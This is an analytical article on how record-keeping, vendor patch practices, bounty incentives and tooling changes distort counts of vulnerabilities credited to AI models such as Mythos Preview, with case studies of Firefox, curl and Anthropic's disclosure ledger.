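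### How record-keeping moves the count

These problems are older than AI bug-finding. Christey and Martin worked on vulnerability databases, and in *Buying Into the Bias* (2013) they complained about the statistics people drew from them. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) lists the four sources of bias in their framework: what researchers choose to examine, what they publish, how a database assigns identifiers, and errors in analysing and rating each flaw. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) avoids using CVE counts as an absolute measure because they may reflect a vendor's policy better than a system's security.

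**Grouping and duplicates.** One identifier can cover several bugs. Mozilla published 176 CVE records from January to April 2026 but fixed 271 AI-found bugs in Firefox 150 alone, so counting records would give a different estimate of what a model found than counting bugs. Several people can also report the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues describe a flaw in the programming language PHP that three parties reported within six weeks, which should appear only once in the CVE list. If many finders run similar tools on the same popular code, the number of reports will grow faster than the number of distinct flaws found.

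Issuers later withdraw some vulnerability records that are duplicates or invalid. The latest months have had less time for this clean-up, so their counts can be higher now than they will be in a year. An analyst can reduce the problem by comparing copies of the list from 31 October 2025 and 31 October 2026, counting only the valid records in each.

**Batches and holidays.** On 25 March, issuers published 619 records, the highest daily figure in Gamblin's data up to April. Of these, 248 came from Patchstack, which handles flaws in add-ons for the website software WordPress, 116 from the Linux kernel project and 87 from Apple. If Patchstack had published a week later, its 248 records would have counted toward April instead of March. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that dips often occur because people are on holiday or ill.

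**Late review and missing scores.** From mid-April, GitHub's staff took about a week to review new advisories, and later took several weeks for a meaningful share of them. Anyone who counts only reviewed advisories will therefore date many spring discoveries to summer. Counts of severe flaws also omit records without a severity score, and Lbath and colleagues point out that some recent Linux kernel records do not have scores yet. Because the NVD decided in April to enrich only priority records, the effect of missing scores is harder to compare across the year.

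Lbath and colleagues use the issuer's severity score where there is one, then CISA's, then the NVD's. The share of records rated Critical or High (at least 7 out of 10) was 46% in 2025 and 56% from July to October 2026. Trend Micro found that the share of critical flaws had roughly halved. Critical starts at 9, so these findings can both be true if the share between 7 and 9 grew while the share at 9 or above shrank. Different scorers may also explain some of the difference. With the mix of issuers held at its 2025 level, the Critical or High share was already rising before Mythos, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024 and 46% in 2025.

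### Patch totals at Microsoft and Oracle

News reports often cite the number of fixes in a vendor's security release instead of a count from the CVE list. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, known as Patch Tuesday. Its July 2026 release contained 570 fixes according to Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), 622 according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026), and more than 630 according to The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026).

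The differences probably come from what each source includes. Some totals add flaws in other companies' components, and some add browser flaws that Microsoft had disclosed earlier in the month. Cyber Daily (2026) reported in September that Microsoft had apparently published no desktop browser advisories before Patch Tuesday for the second month in a row. Such a change affects any total that includes early browser disclosures.

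By Qualys's count, Microsoft fixed 570 flaws in July, 400 in August and 974 in September. A study comparing July with August would find a 30% fall, and one comparing July with September would find a 71% rise. Microsoft's ability to find flaws is unlikely to have changed that much in two months. The differences probably depend more on when fixes were ready to ship.

Year-over-year comparisons can also mislead when the earlier month was unusual. Microsoft's October 2025 release was its largest monthly release at the time, with 195 flaws, including third-party ones. Zero Day Initiative's *The October 2025 Security Update Review* (2025) suggested that Microsoft might have been releasing as many patches as possible before support for Windows 10 ended. Comparing October 2026 with that month will understate the growth.

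Oracle's totals depend on whether one counts patches or flaws. If a flaw sits in a component that ten Oracle products share, Oracle may list ten patches for it. Tenable's *Oracle October 2025 Critical Patch Update Addresses 170 CVEs* (2025) and Tenable's *Oracle July 2026 Critical Patch Update Addresses 1235 CVEs* (2026) give both figures:

| Oracle's quarterly release | October 2025 | July 2026 | Growth |
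|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 374 | 1,449 | 3.9 times |
| Distinct CVEs | 170 | 1,235 | 7.3 times |

The number of distinct flaws grew nearly twice as much as the number of patches. Even the number of flaws is uncertain, since Oracle's *July 2026 Critical Patch Update Released* (2026) gives 1,434 for the same release. Many patches also fix code that Oracle didn't write. Ojha (2025), in *Oracle Critical Patch Update, October 2025 Security Update Review*, counted 298 of the 374 October patches as fixes for flaws in outside components, mostly open-source code that Oracle builds into its products. A flaw that somebody else finds in that code still adds to Oracle's total.

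Oracle also changed its schedule in May 2026, adding monthly updates for urgent flaws to its quarterly ones, as *Record-Breaking Patch Day* (2026) reports. Oracle's June advisory (2026) lists 245 patches. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) compares the 1,449 patches of July 2026 with 309 in July 2025. But the earlier figure comes from a time when Oracle released all routine fixes quarterly. Adding June's patches to July's may count some fixes twice, and leaving them out may miss others. An analyst would need to match patches by CVE identifier across all of Oracle's releases.

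Oracle attributes the July record to wider product coverage and a broader scope as well as to AI and faster engineering. SOCRadar (2026) reports that Oracle's in-house analysis used systems from both Anthropic and OpenAI. So even an exact count of Oracle's own discoveries would not isolate Mythos Preview's contribution.

### Whether more disclosures mean more security

Finding a flaw is useful mainly because somebody can fix it before attackers use it. VulnCheck lists vulnerabilities for which it has evidence of real attacks. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) checked 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI help against this list and found 14 of them (1.3%) on it. He considers this about the same as the 1.4% rate for all vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, and concludes that AI-found flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited.

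The two percentages are not quite comparable. Garrity gets 1.4% by dividing the 495 flaws added to the exploited list in those six months, many of them older flaws, by the number of CVE records published in the same period. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed set of AI-found flaws that attackers used. The closest equivalent for all flaws published in that half-year is about 0.6%, since attackers exploited roughly 200 within 31 days and the 1.4% implies about 35,000 published records.

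AI-found flaws might therefore attract attackers more than the average flaw, perhaps because people use AI tools to search popular products. Attackers have also had different amounts of time to exploit them, so 0.6% is not a fair benchmark either. A proper test would compare each AI-found flaw with others of the same age, severity and product type. With only 14 cases, random variation alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%.

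The number of flaws exploited within 31 days is more informative than the ratio of newly exploited flaws to published records. The number was 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 and about 200 in the first half of 2026, so the large increase in new records had not brought a large increase in quick attacks by June. The ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%, but it would also fall if issuers published thousands of old, harmless records. Garrity warns that evidence of attacks often arrives months or years late. CyberScoop notes that none of the big AI bug-hunting programmes had been running for the full half-year.

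Garrity also finds that the median time from a CVE record to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, which seems to contradict the steady delays in the CISA data. But VulnCheck's list differs from CISA's, and Lbath and colleagues exclude flaws that took more than 90 days to be exploited. Since the number of attacks in the first month barely changed, the fall in Garrity's median may be due more to which older flaws VulnCheck added than to faster attackers.

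None of these figures measures how many attacks the fixes prevented. A flat number of attacks could mean that defenders were fixing flaws no attacker would have found, or that attacks would have risen sharply if defenders had fixed fewer flaws. Lbath and colleagues similarly cannot tell whether defenders absorbed the extra flaws or attackers are not yet using AI at scale, because the records fit both explanations.

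The extra disclosures plausibly helped. FIRST's update found that vendors were putting more fixes into each release without releasing more often, so a customer who installs the same number of updates fixes more vulnerabilities. But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos Preview could use a public patch to write an attack on a browser engine within hours, and Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. A disclosure can therefore temporarily increase the risk to customers who install updates late.

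The most direct measure of security would be the number of exploitable flaws still in the software people run. Nobody can count those, so researchers studying uplift have to choose among substitutes.

| Outcome measure | What it captures | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records published | Flaws that reach the public list | Backfilling, grouping and release dates change it without any new discovery |
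| High and Critical records | Flaws that a scorer considers serious | Scorers disagree, and new records may have no score |
| Records that name an AI finder | Flaws whose finder disclosed the use of AI | Most records name no tool, and other people might have found the flaw anyway |
| Patches in a vendor's release | Fixes shipped across all products | One flaw can need many patches, some of them for outside code |
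| Share of reports that reviewers confirm | How often a tool's findings hold up | It rises if finders send only their safest findings, even if they miss more |
| Share of reports with a fix | Whether findings lead to repairs | It depends on maintainers' time, and recent reports have had less of it |
| Time from report to fix | Speed of repair for finished cases | It leaves out reports that are still waiting |
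| Number of flaws exploited | Attacks that somebody detected | Evidence comes late, and prevented attacks leave no trace |
| Exploited flaws as a share of records | How much of the list needs urgent attention | It falls when issuers add many harmless records |
| Flaws left, estimated from overlapping searches | The stock that attackers could still find | The estimate is too low when tools find the same easy flaws |

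## How reporting incentives change the record

A flaw enters these counts only after somebody reports it, rates it and decides whom to credit. The people who do this have money, reputation or working hours at stake. Many of their rules changed in 2026, some within weeks of the Mythos announcement.

### Who gains from a higher or lower count

Anthropic sells access to its models, so it gains when the public hears that they find many serious flaws. Its own figures are therefore likely to be too high, and its model's severity ratings are. In findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% High or Critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). Garrity suspects that Claude was working from a generic prompt. Without information about how people use a program, a model may rate flaws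 by their worst case, so the gap need not come from a commercial motive. Whatever the cause, an analyst who relies on Claude's ratings will count too many serious flaws.

Vendors with early access have reasons to fix flaws quietly, which spares them embarrassment, gives attackers less to work with and keeps CVE counts down. But vendors that sell security products may also want customers to know that they use the most advanced tools, which increases the credit the model gets. In its May update, Anthropic cited Palo Alto Networks, whose latest release had over five times as many patches as usual. Garrity's count of Palo Alto Networks' disclosures from January to mid-May was only 37% above the previous year's. Both figures can be right, because the larger one describes a single release. Anthropic picked that release from the output of about 50 organisations, so it is a poor guide to the typical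 partner.

For open-source maintainers, another CVE record mostly means more work. Stenberg writes that he aims to turn down more reports of flaws that harm no real user, and curl is gradually raising its threshold for a Low rating. Both changes reduce the number of CVE records, mainly among low-severity flaws. The reduction is limited because a reporter can appeal a rejection, and another issuer may then assign the identifier. Maintainers can also gain from publicity about their workload. When Stenberg announced the July pause in *curl summer of bliss* (2026), he noted that companies with paid support contracts would still get full service. No new customers signed up, so this incentive seems to have been weak.

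Bounty hunters have reason to send many reports and to rate the flaws as severe, because severe flaws pay more. Stenberg says researchers almost never understate a problem.

Rival tool sellers gain if Mythos looks ordinary. In May, ZeroPath, one of those sellers, called the single vulnerability Mythos found in curl "hopeful news" and wrote that existing products already delivered comparable results. It compared that one vulnerability with nearly 170 issues that curl had fixed after an earlier researcher's work. But the 170 include bugs of every kind, and the Mythos report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, so a fair comparison would count either all bugs or only vulnerabilities on both sides.

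VulnCheck sells data that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first. It benefits when free sources look unreliable and when most flaws turn out not to be urgent, so its reviews of Anthropic probably lean towards finding fault. But in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the firm credits Anthropic with 442 CVEs, nearly twice the 230 on Anthropic's own dashboard. VulnCheck also searched advisories and Linux code changes, which explains at least part of the difference.

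### Anthropic's public ledger

In mid-April, VulnCheck searched the CVE list for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Of these, 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in software connected to them, and 40 credited its researchers or their collaborators. Garrity could explicitly tie only one of the 40, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, to Glasswing. That link came from Anthropic's announcement, because the credit in the record mentions only "Claude". Another 28 of the 40 concerned Firefox. Mozilla published them in February and March, with credits that also name Claude but no version.

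Anthropic launched a dashboard and a ledger of its open-source findings on 22 May. A ledger entry starts as a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Readers can't learn anything about the flaw from the hash, but they can check the details against it once Anthropic publishes them. The project's name and any CVE identifier appear only when the disclosure waiting period ends. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, points out that "disclosed" here means reported to maintainers, so the public may not know about a disclosed flaw.

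The May figures below come from Coopersmith and from Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, and the November figures come from the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after review by an outside firm | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
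| Total reported ("disclosed") | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November the findings also had 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories, and some findings had both.

Garrity's early criticisms of the ledger hold up well. In June the ledger gave CVE identifiers for only 14 of its 27 fixed findings, although he found that all 27 had one. It also omitted the FreeBSD flaw and had not changed since its launch almost three weeks earlier. By September Anthropic had made only two bulk updates, so an entry's stated reveal date could differ from the date outsiders could first read it. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Analysts would therefore make errors if they dated discoveries by the ledger or credited Anthropic with every patch in it.

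VulnCheck's November review is less reliable. It counts ledger entries marked as fixed, and found 217 in all and only 15 since September. Poireault (2026) repeated both numbers in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Over roughly the same period, patched findings on the dashboard rose by 208, from 421 to 629. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic keeps an entry's details hidden for some time after the patch. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also checked the review against the dashboard and concluded that part of the criticism rests on a misreading.

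The review also notes that ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. The review takes the increase as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but the definition doesn't support that reading. Findings that somebody else had already reported are counted among the 419 "withdrawn" entries, which also include other retractions. The duplicates still matter because they make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries, and the 37,966 candidates may well contain many repeats too.

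Anthropic's "true positive rate" of 94.2% covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that others had already reported or that the maintainers will not fix. A stricter definition can give a much lower rate. Of the 45 findings in the November scan, the curl project judged 41 (91%) to be real problems but only five (11%) to be vulnerabilities.

Anthropic attributes the slow pace of reporting to the need for human review. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that, as of October, people had reviewed about 6,000 of over 29,000 candidates. The table is consistent with that explanation. From May to November, candidates rose by 65% while reports more than tripled. Direct reports, which skip the outside review, account for 60% of the increase in reports. The total of 5,087 reports therefore depends heavily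 on how many reviewers Anthropic pays and how many maintainers accept unreviewed findings.

### Why the ledger cannot measure uplift

Like a finder credit, a ledger entry shows who found a flaw but not whether someone else would have found it by the same date. The ledger also pools Mythos Preview with other Claude models, so its totals do not show how many flaws are credited to Mythos alone. It leaves out the flaws that partners such as Microsoft find in their own products, which Cornelißen notes outsiders cannot measure. Those flaws could be a large part of what Mythos contributed.

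The 18 flaws with early patches are a small exception. Somebody else had evidently dealt with them already, so reporting them added little or nothing. For a flaw patched after Anthropic's report, nobody can tell whether someone else would have found it, because the patch ended everyone else's search.

Anthropic's backlog could provide a better estimate of what share of bugs others would find without its help. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers through that route. Some of the rest are repeats or known issues, and others are real bugs that have yet to be reported to maintainers. Suppose 1,000 such bugs wait for six months, and other people find and fix 150 of them in that time. The estimate for six months would then be about 15%.

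The estimate is imperfect because Anthropic prioritizes severe flaws, so the flaws left waiting are not typical, and because publicity around Mythos may have led other people to search harder. But the 15% would still be an observation about the counterfactual, and Anthropic could publish it without revealing any unpatched flaw.

### Glasswing's confidentiality terms

When Glasswing began, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz, Anthropic said the partners had wanted this because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers. In May 2026 Anthropic loosened the terms. Partners may now say they take part and share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they follow the usual disclosure norms. Some lawmakers had argued that the secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage.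 One of them, US Representative Josh Gottheimer, wrote to Anthropic that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks.

The change complicates comparisons between partners and other firms. Suppose a partner finds 20 flaws a month in other people's software from April to July. Under the old terms it passes on 5 a month, and under the new ones it passes on 15. The number that can reach the public record triples even though the partner finds flaws at the same rate. Firms outside Glasswing never had such terms, so their records show no similar jump. A comparison of the two groups would wrongly attribute the effect of the new terms to the model.

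The real effect was probably smaller than that. Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla had already credited Mythos in public, and the old terms evidently did not stop them from patching their own products. The new terms are more likely to have changed how often partners name Mythos and how often they report flaws in outside code. Some of the change would show up late because the usual 90-day wait applies, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*. A flaw that a partner first reported in mid-May might become public in mid-August.

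### Bug bounties in a flood of AI reports

A bounty can make it profitable to submit reports that are mostly invalid. Suppose a programme pays $600 for a valid report, a chatbot can draft a report in ten minutes, and 2% of those drafts are valid. The submitter earns $12 per draft on average, or $72 an hour, while the programme's staff have to reject 49 reports for every one they accept.

curl had paid bounties since April 2019. Stenberg called the decision to stop "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting" in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), and payments ended on 31 January 2026. The project also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, found GitHub unsuitable, and moved back on 1 March without restoring the rewards. By 22 April reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and curl was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality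 Chaos* (2026). In 2025 it had confirmed about 5%. Twice as many reports at three times the confirmation rate means about six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities.

Ending payments may explain much of the improvement in quality, because it removed the reason to send junk. It can hardly explain why the total number of reports doubled, which is more likely due to better AI tools. Mythos Preview was probably not the main tool responsible, since the improvement began in March, before the model was announced, and few people outside Anthropic had access to it at the time.

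Other programmes changed their rules in the same months. HackerOne paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty on 27 March, eleven days before the Mythos announcement, and gave the growth of AI-assisted discovery as a reason. The programme rewarded work on widely used open-source software, with 80% of the money reserved for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them. Google also stopped accepting AI-generated reports in March, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026).

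The pause ended payments at Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, which had relied on the Internet Bug Bounty since 2016. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* states that the project did not make the decision. That makes Node.js a better test of the effect of payments than curl, which stopped paying because of the reports it received. A researcher could compare valid reports at Node.js with those at similar projects that never paid.

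GitHub kept its public bounty but cut the rates by at least half at every severity level from 27 July. It had paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw. GitHub (2026) now lists $10,000 for critical flaws, $5,000 for high, $2,000 for medium and $250 for low. It also requires a minimum "signal" on HackerOne, a score based on how a researcher's past reports fared. An invitation-only tier still pays $30,000 or more for critical flaws. Reports filed before 27 July kept the old rates, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Hunters therefore had good reason to submit finished work before then, which could produce a peak in July and a dip in August.

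### How a payout change moves valid reports

Suppose a hunter wants at least $100 an hour. A flaw that takes H hours to find is worth pursuing if its payout B, in dollars, is at least 100H. The hunter will spend up to 200 hours on a flaw that pays $20,000 and up to 100 hours on one that pays $10,000.

Now suppose a product contains 190 flaws that hunters could find. Fifty take up to 50 hours each, another 50 take between 50 and 100 hours, 60 take between 100 and 200, and 30 take between 200 and 400. A new AI tool halves all of these times. If hunters pursue every flaw that is worth their while, the programme receives this many valid reports:

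| Payout per flaw | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 160 |
| $20,000 | 160 | 190 |

Without the tool, cutting the payout from $20,000 to $10,000 reduces valid reports from 160 to 100. If hunters get the tool in the same month as the cut, the count stays at 160, so the tool appears to have had no effect even though it added 60 reports at the lower payout. If the programme instead doubles its payout from $10,000 in the month that hunters get a useless tool, the count rises from 100 to 160, and the tool appears to have found 60 flaws.

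Under this rule, a tool that makes hunters k times faster has the same effect as multiplying the payout by k. An analyst cannot tell the two apart from the count of valid reports alone, and so also needs the programme's payment history. Real hunters follow the rule less closely, because some work for reputation and others move to programmes that pay better.

### Duplicate reports and unnamed tools

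When several hunters report the same flaw, a programme usually pays the first hunter and closes the other reports as duplicates. Outsiders rarely see the duplicates, which are valuable evidence because each one shows that somebody else found the flaw independently.

Suppose Mythos users are the first to report 20 flaws to a bounty programme in one quarter, and other hunters report 12 of the same flaws before the quarter ends. The public credits show 20 finds for Mythos. Without those users, the programme would still have learned of the 12, so Mythos added at most eight. The true number could be lower, because nobody else can report a flaw once it is fixed.

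curl makes both accepted and rejected reports public once it has dealt with them, so outsiders can look for duplicates there. In April Stenberg was already seeing duplicates so similar in their details that he took them as a sign of AI use. If two hunters use the same model, though, a duplicate shows only that the second hunter was unnecessary, and the model may still have been essential to both.

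Credits seldom show which model a hunter used. Stenberg says that reporters rarely name their tool and that the curl project doesn't care which one they used. By November he believed that AI had played some part in all the hundreds of reports from the previous few months. A hunter may leave out the tool to take the credit personally, or because the programme rejects AI-generated work. An employee of a company that sells AI tools has an incentive to name the company's tool. Reports that name a tool will therefore over-represent companies promoting their own products.

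Even a detailed credit may not identify the model used. Luna Tong at Anthropic found the severe curl flaw fixed in October, CVE-2026-92392, with the company's OSS Scanner, but Stenberg could only presume that Anthropic's models were involved. The flaw is a notable success for Anthropic after the modest result in May, but it can't be counted as a Mythos Preview finding.

### Checks on the records

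The validity rate is the share of submissions that are confirmed as vulnerabilities, and an analyst can calculate it separately for each month and reporting channel. If a new rule only deters junk reports, the rate rises but the number of confirmed vulnerabilities stays about the same. For example, if a programme goes from 10 valid reports out of 100 to 10 out of 40, its rate rises from 10% to 25% even though it hasn't found more vulnerabilities. At curl both the rate and the number rose, so better tools are a plausible part of the explanation. The comparison works only while the project's standard stays the same, and curl's standard for flaws rated Low became stricter during the autumn.

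A stricter bar for Low severity ratings should reduce the number of Low flaws without changing the number of High ones. If ratings are inflated, the record should show more High flaws but no more flaws overall. GitHub pays eight times as much for a Medium flaw as for a Low one, so bug bounty hunters have a strong reason to argue over which of the two ratings a flaw gets. The best check is to have one person rate a random sample of old and new flaws without knowing their dates or finders. Epoch AI's restriction to well-known organisations takes less work, but those organisations' own ratings can still change over time.

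If a model helps a vendor's own staff find flaws, the number they find should rise. Their share of all reported flaws is a less reliable measure because it also depends on how many reports come from outside. For example, a vendor with 50 internal finds and 50 outside reports in one quarter might close its bug bounty and get 50 and 25 the next. The internal share would rise from 50% to 67%, although staff found nothing extra. A new policy on publishing internal finds can also change the share, and only the vendor's private bug tracker can show whether staff found more flaws.

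The CVE record for the curl flaw from the Mythos scan was published 53 days after its identifier was reserved. Comparing these two dates across an issuer's records can help explain a peak in publications. If an issuer publishes 300 records in June but reserved most of the identifiers between January and March, the June peak reflects a backlog or a release schedule. The comparison works best for issuers that reserve an identifier after confirming a flaw, as curl did here. If an issuer reserves blocks of identifiers in advance, the reservation dates are weak evidence of when it found the flaws.

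A single flaw can also change the gap. After confirming CVE-2026-92392 in September, curl brought its next release forward by two weeks, so the other vulnerabilities fixed in that release became public earlier. On 26 October the project began handling Low and Medium flaws openly on GitHub, where anyone can see a new identifier as soon as curl assigns it. The official record still appears only with the release that contains the fix, which can be weeks later. An analyst who switches from the CVE list to curl's GitHub page partway through a study would therefore see flaws appear earlier, even if people were finding them no faster.

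## Separating the model from its harness, computing budget and staff

Suppose an analyst has allowed for every change in reporting rules and still concludes that a company found more flaws after it got Mythos Preview. The company probably changed a lot besides the model. Its engineers wrote new prompts, gave the model tools, chose which files to scan and how often, and built a way to test the findings automatically. Its managers, who had read about Mythos, may have freed people to check the findings and fix the flaws.

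### What a company changes along with the model

The number of runs matters because a model's search is partly random. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview through its harness about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. If a company ran its old model once and runs the new one a thousand times, the larger budget may explain much of the increase in flaws found.

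Companies also choose which code the model searches. According to a passage that Fort quotes in *System Over Model*, Anthropic has Claude rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, then starts with the highest-rated files. A good ranking would help an older model find bugs too.

Results also depend on the staff who use the model. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security vendors consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and separated exploitable flaws from noise. Tenable, which sells security tools, says in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that its own testing took more than 500 hours, and experts who spent that long with the previous model would also have found some flaws.

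Management attention is harder to trace, though it can decide how many of the findings get fixed.

### Crossing two models with two harnesses

The standard way to separate the effects of two changes is to test all four combinations of old and new. In an invented example, a program contains 1,000 flaws. In one quarter, the old model spots 100 of them and the new model spots 200. With the old harness, staff check every suspected flaw by hand and have time to confirm 30. With the new harness, the model writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw, and staff look only at those that a test reproduces. The old model writes a working test for 40% of the flaws it spots, and the new model for 80%.

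| Confirmed flaws | Old harness | New harness | Gain from the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| New model | 30 | 160 | 130 |
| Gain from the new model | 0 | 120 | |

The company replaces the model and the harness at once and goes from 30 confirmed flaws to 160. If it had changed the model first, the model would have added nothing to the count and the harness 130. If it had changed the harness first, the harness would have added 10 and the model 120. So the model's share of the increase is 0% or 92%, depending on the order.

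Statisticians call this an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one change depends on the other. With Y(model, harness) for the number of confirmed flaws, its size is

Y(new, new) − Y(old, new) − Y(new, old) + Y(old, old) = 160 − 40 − 30 + 30 = 120

If the result were zero, the new model would add the same number of flaws with either harness, and it would make sense to credit it with a percentage of the increase. Here, a Shapley split would credit the model with 60 flaws, halfway between the 0 and the 120.

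The company sees only the 30 and the 160. To decide whether the new model is worth its price now that the harness exists, it also needs the 40, which it can get by running the old model in the new harness. If the budget and staffing level had also changed, there would be 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and a before-and-after comparison would show only two of them.

### Firefox

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes what Mozilla changed around the model. Mozilla had earlier tried having models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read the riskiest code in its Firefox browser, but too many of their reports were wrong for the method to be practical at scale. In February 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla a batch of Firefox bugs. After fixing them, Mozilla built a harness on top of its fuzzing system so that a model could write and run test cases.

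Mozilla's engineers first had Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways out of the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer. They watched the early runs and adjusted the prompts, then spread the work over many virtual machines, each searching one target file. They also built steps to remove duplicates, sort bugs by urgency and track the fixes. Opus 4.6 found what Mozilla calls "an impressive amount of previously-unknown vulnerabilities". When Mozilla got Mythos Preview, it could put the model into a pipeline that already worked.

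Mozilla's chart shows roughly 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. The exact values, which Willison (2026) lists in a post with the same title, are 17 to 31 a month in 2025, then 25, 61, 76 and 423 from January to April 2026. Mozilla splits the April total by source:

| Source of the April fixes | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
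| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | About 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | About 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | About 37 |

Mozilla says only that the last three groups each account for roughly a third of 111 bugs. On that basis, Mythos accounts for about 308 of the 423 fixes, or 73%. The other 115 fixes would still have made April a record month, at more than five times the 2025 monthly average of 21.5. The 41 outside reports alone exceed the total for any month of 2025, so other things besides Mythos had clearly changed too.

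The 115 is not the counterfactual, however, because without Mythos, Mozilla would probably have run Opus 4.6 more and found some of the same bugs. Its engineers would also have had more time for everything else. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. The chart counts fixes, so it would have shown a smaller rise with Mozilla's usual staffing, however many bugs the model found.

Mozilla groups the bugs that its own staff find into "rollup" CVEs. Firefox 150 had three of them, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs, 316 in total. Mozilla credits Mythos with 271 bugs in that release, 45 fewer than the total, because the rollups also include bugs found by fuzzing, manual inspection and other models. Mozilla also gave three separate CVEs to bugs that Anthropic's researchers had reported a couple of months earlier. Those are the easiest to trace to Anthropic, but they are not among the 271.

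Mozilla did not publish a run of Opus 4.6 on the same code with an equal budget. Nor did it say how many runs or tokens either model used, or how many findings its staff rejected. Readers of LWN's *Firefox* (2026) argued about the comparison as soon as Mozilla announced the 271 bugs. One cited as a baseline the 22 vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. Another replied that a fair test would run both models on the same code under the same conditions.

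The objection is sound. The 22 seem to be the batch from February, before Mozilla's harness existed. In the two-by-two table, they belong in the cell for the old model and old harness, and the 271 belong in the cell for the new model and new harness. The twelvefold difference therefore reflects everything that changed in between. The 37 or so April fixes from other models are a closer comparison because those models ran in the same pipeline, but Mozilla probably gave most of its computing budget to Mythos.

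The flyingpenguin blog post *Could Mozilla Security Hot Air Fill Mythos Sails?* makes much the same criticism at greater length and with more scorn. It says that Mozilla names two causes, better models and better harnesses, but then credits the 271 bugs to the model. It also cites Mozilla's remark that it is "trivial to swap in" different models, and argues that the pipeline must therefore matter more than the model.

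A pipeline can accept any model and still find far more bugs with one than with another. Mozilla reports that better models improve the entire pipeline by finding more potential bugs, writing better test cases and explaining the bugs more clearly. This resembles the invented example, where the new model helps most in the new harness, but Mozilla doesn't give numbers for the size of the improvement.

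flyingpenguin also argues that three claims cannot all be true: that Mozilla's earlier security work was rigorous, that 271 bugs survived it, and that only Mythos could have found them. But rigorous fuzzing can easily miss bugs of a kind that fuzzing handles badly, such as sandbox escapes. The 271 bugs are decent evidence that AI tools find things that older methods miss. They are not evidence that Opus 4.6 would have missed them, and Mozilla does not say that it would have. It advises other projects to start with any modern model.

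The head-to-head test requested in the post, with overlaps and unique finds published, still seems feasible. Mozilla could run both models in its April harness on the last version before the fixes, with the same files and token allowance. Mythos found all 271 known bugs, so Mozilla would also have to judge any new findings, as with the curl rerun.

### Cheaper models with more help

AISLE and Semgrep tested how much of Mythos's published work other models could do with enough help. Both companies sell code-scanning systems, so they gain if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. Neither company ran Mythos Preview in the tests they published in April.

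Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, took two flaws from Anthropic's announcement, extracted the functions that contained them, and gave each one to eight models. The first flaw, CVE-2026-4747, was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's code for sharing files over a network. The second was a 27-year-old flaw in how OpenBSD handles network traffic. For FreeBSD, Fort also told the models what the function did and which value came from the network. All eight detected that flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Only one model fully worked out the OpenBSD flaw, and another labeled the code robust.

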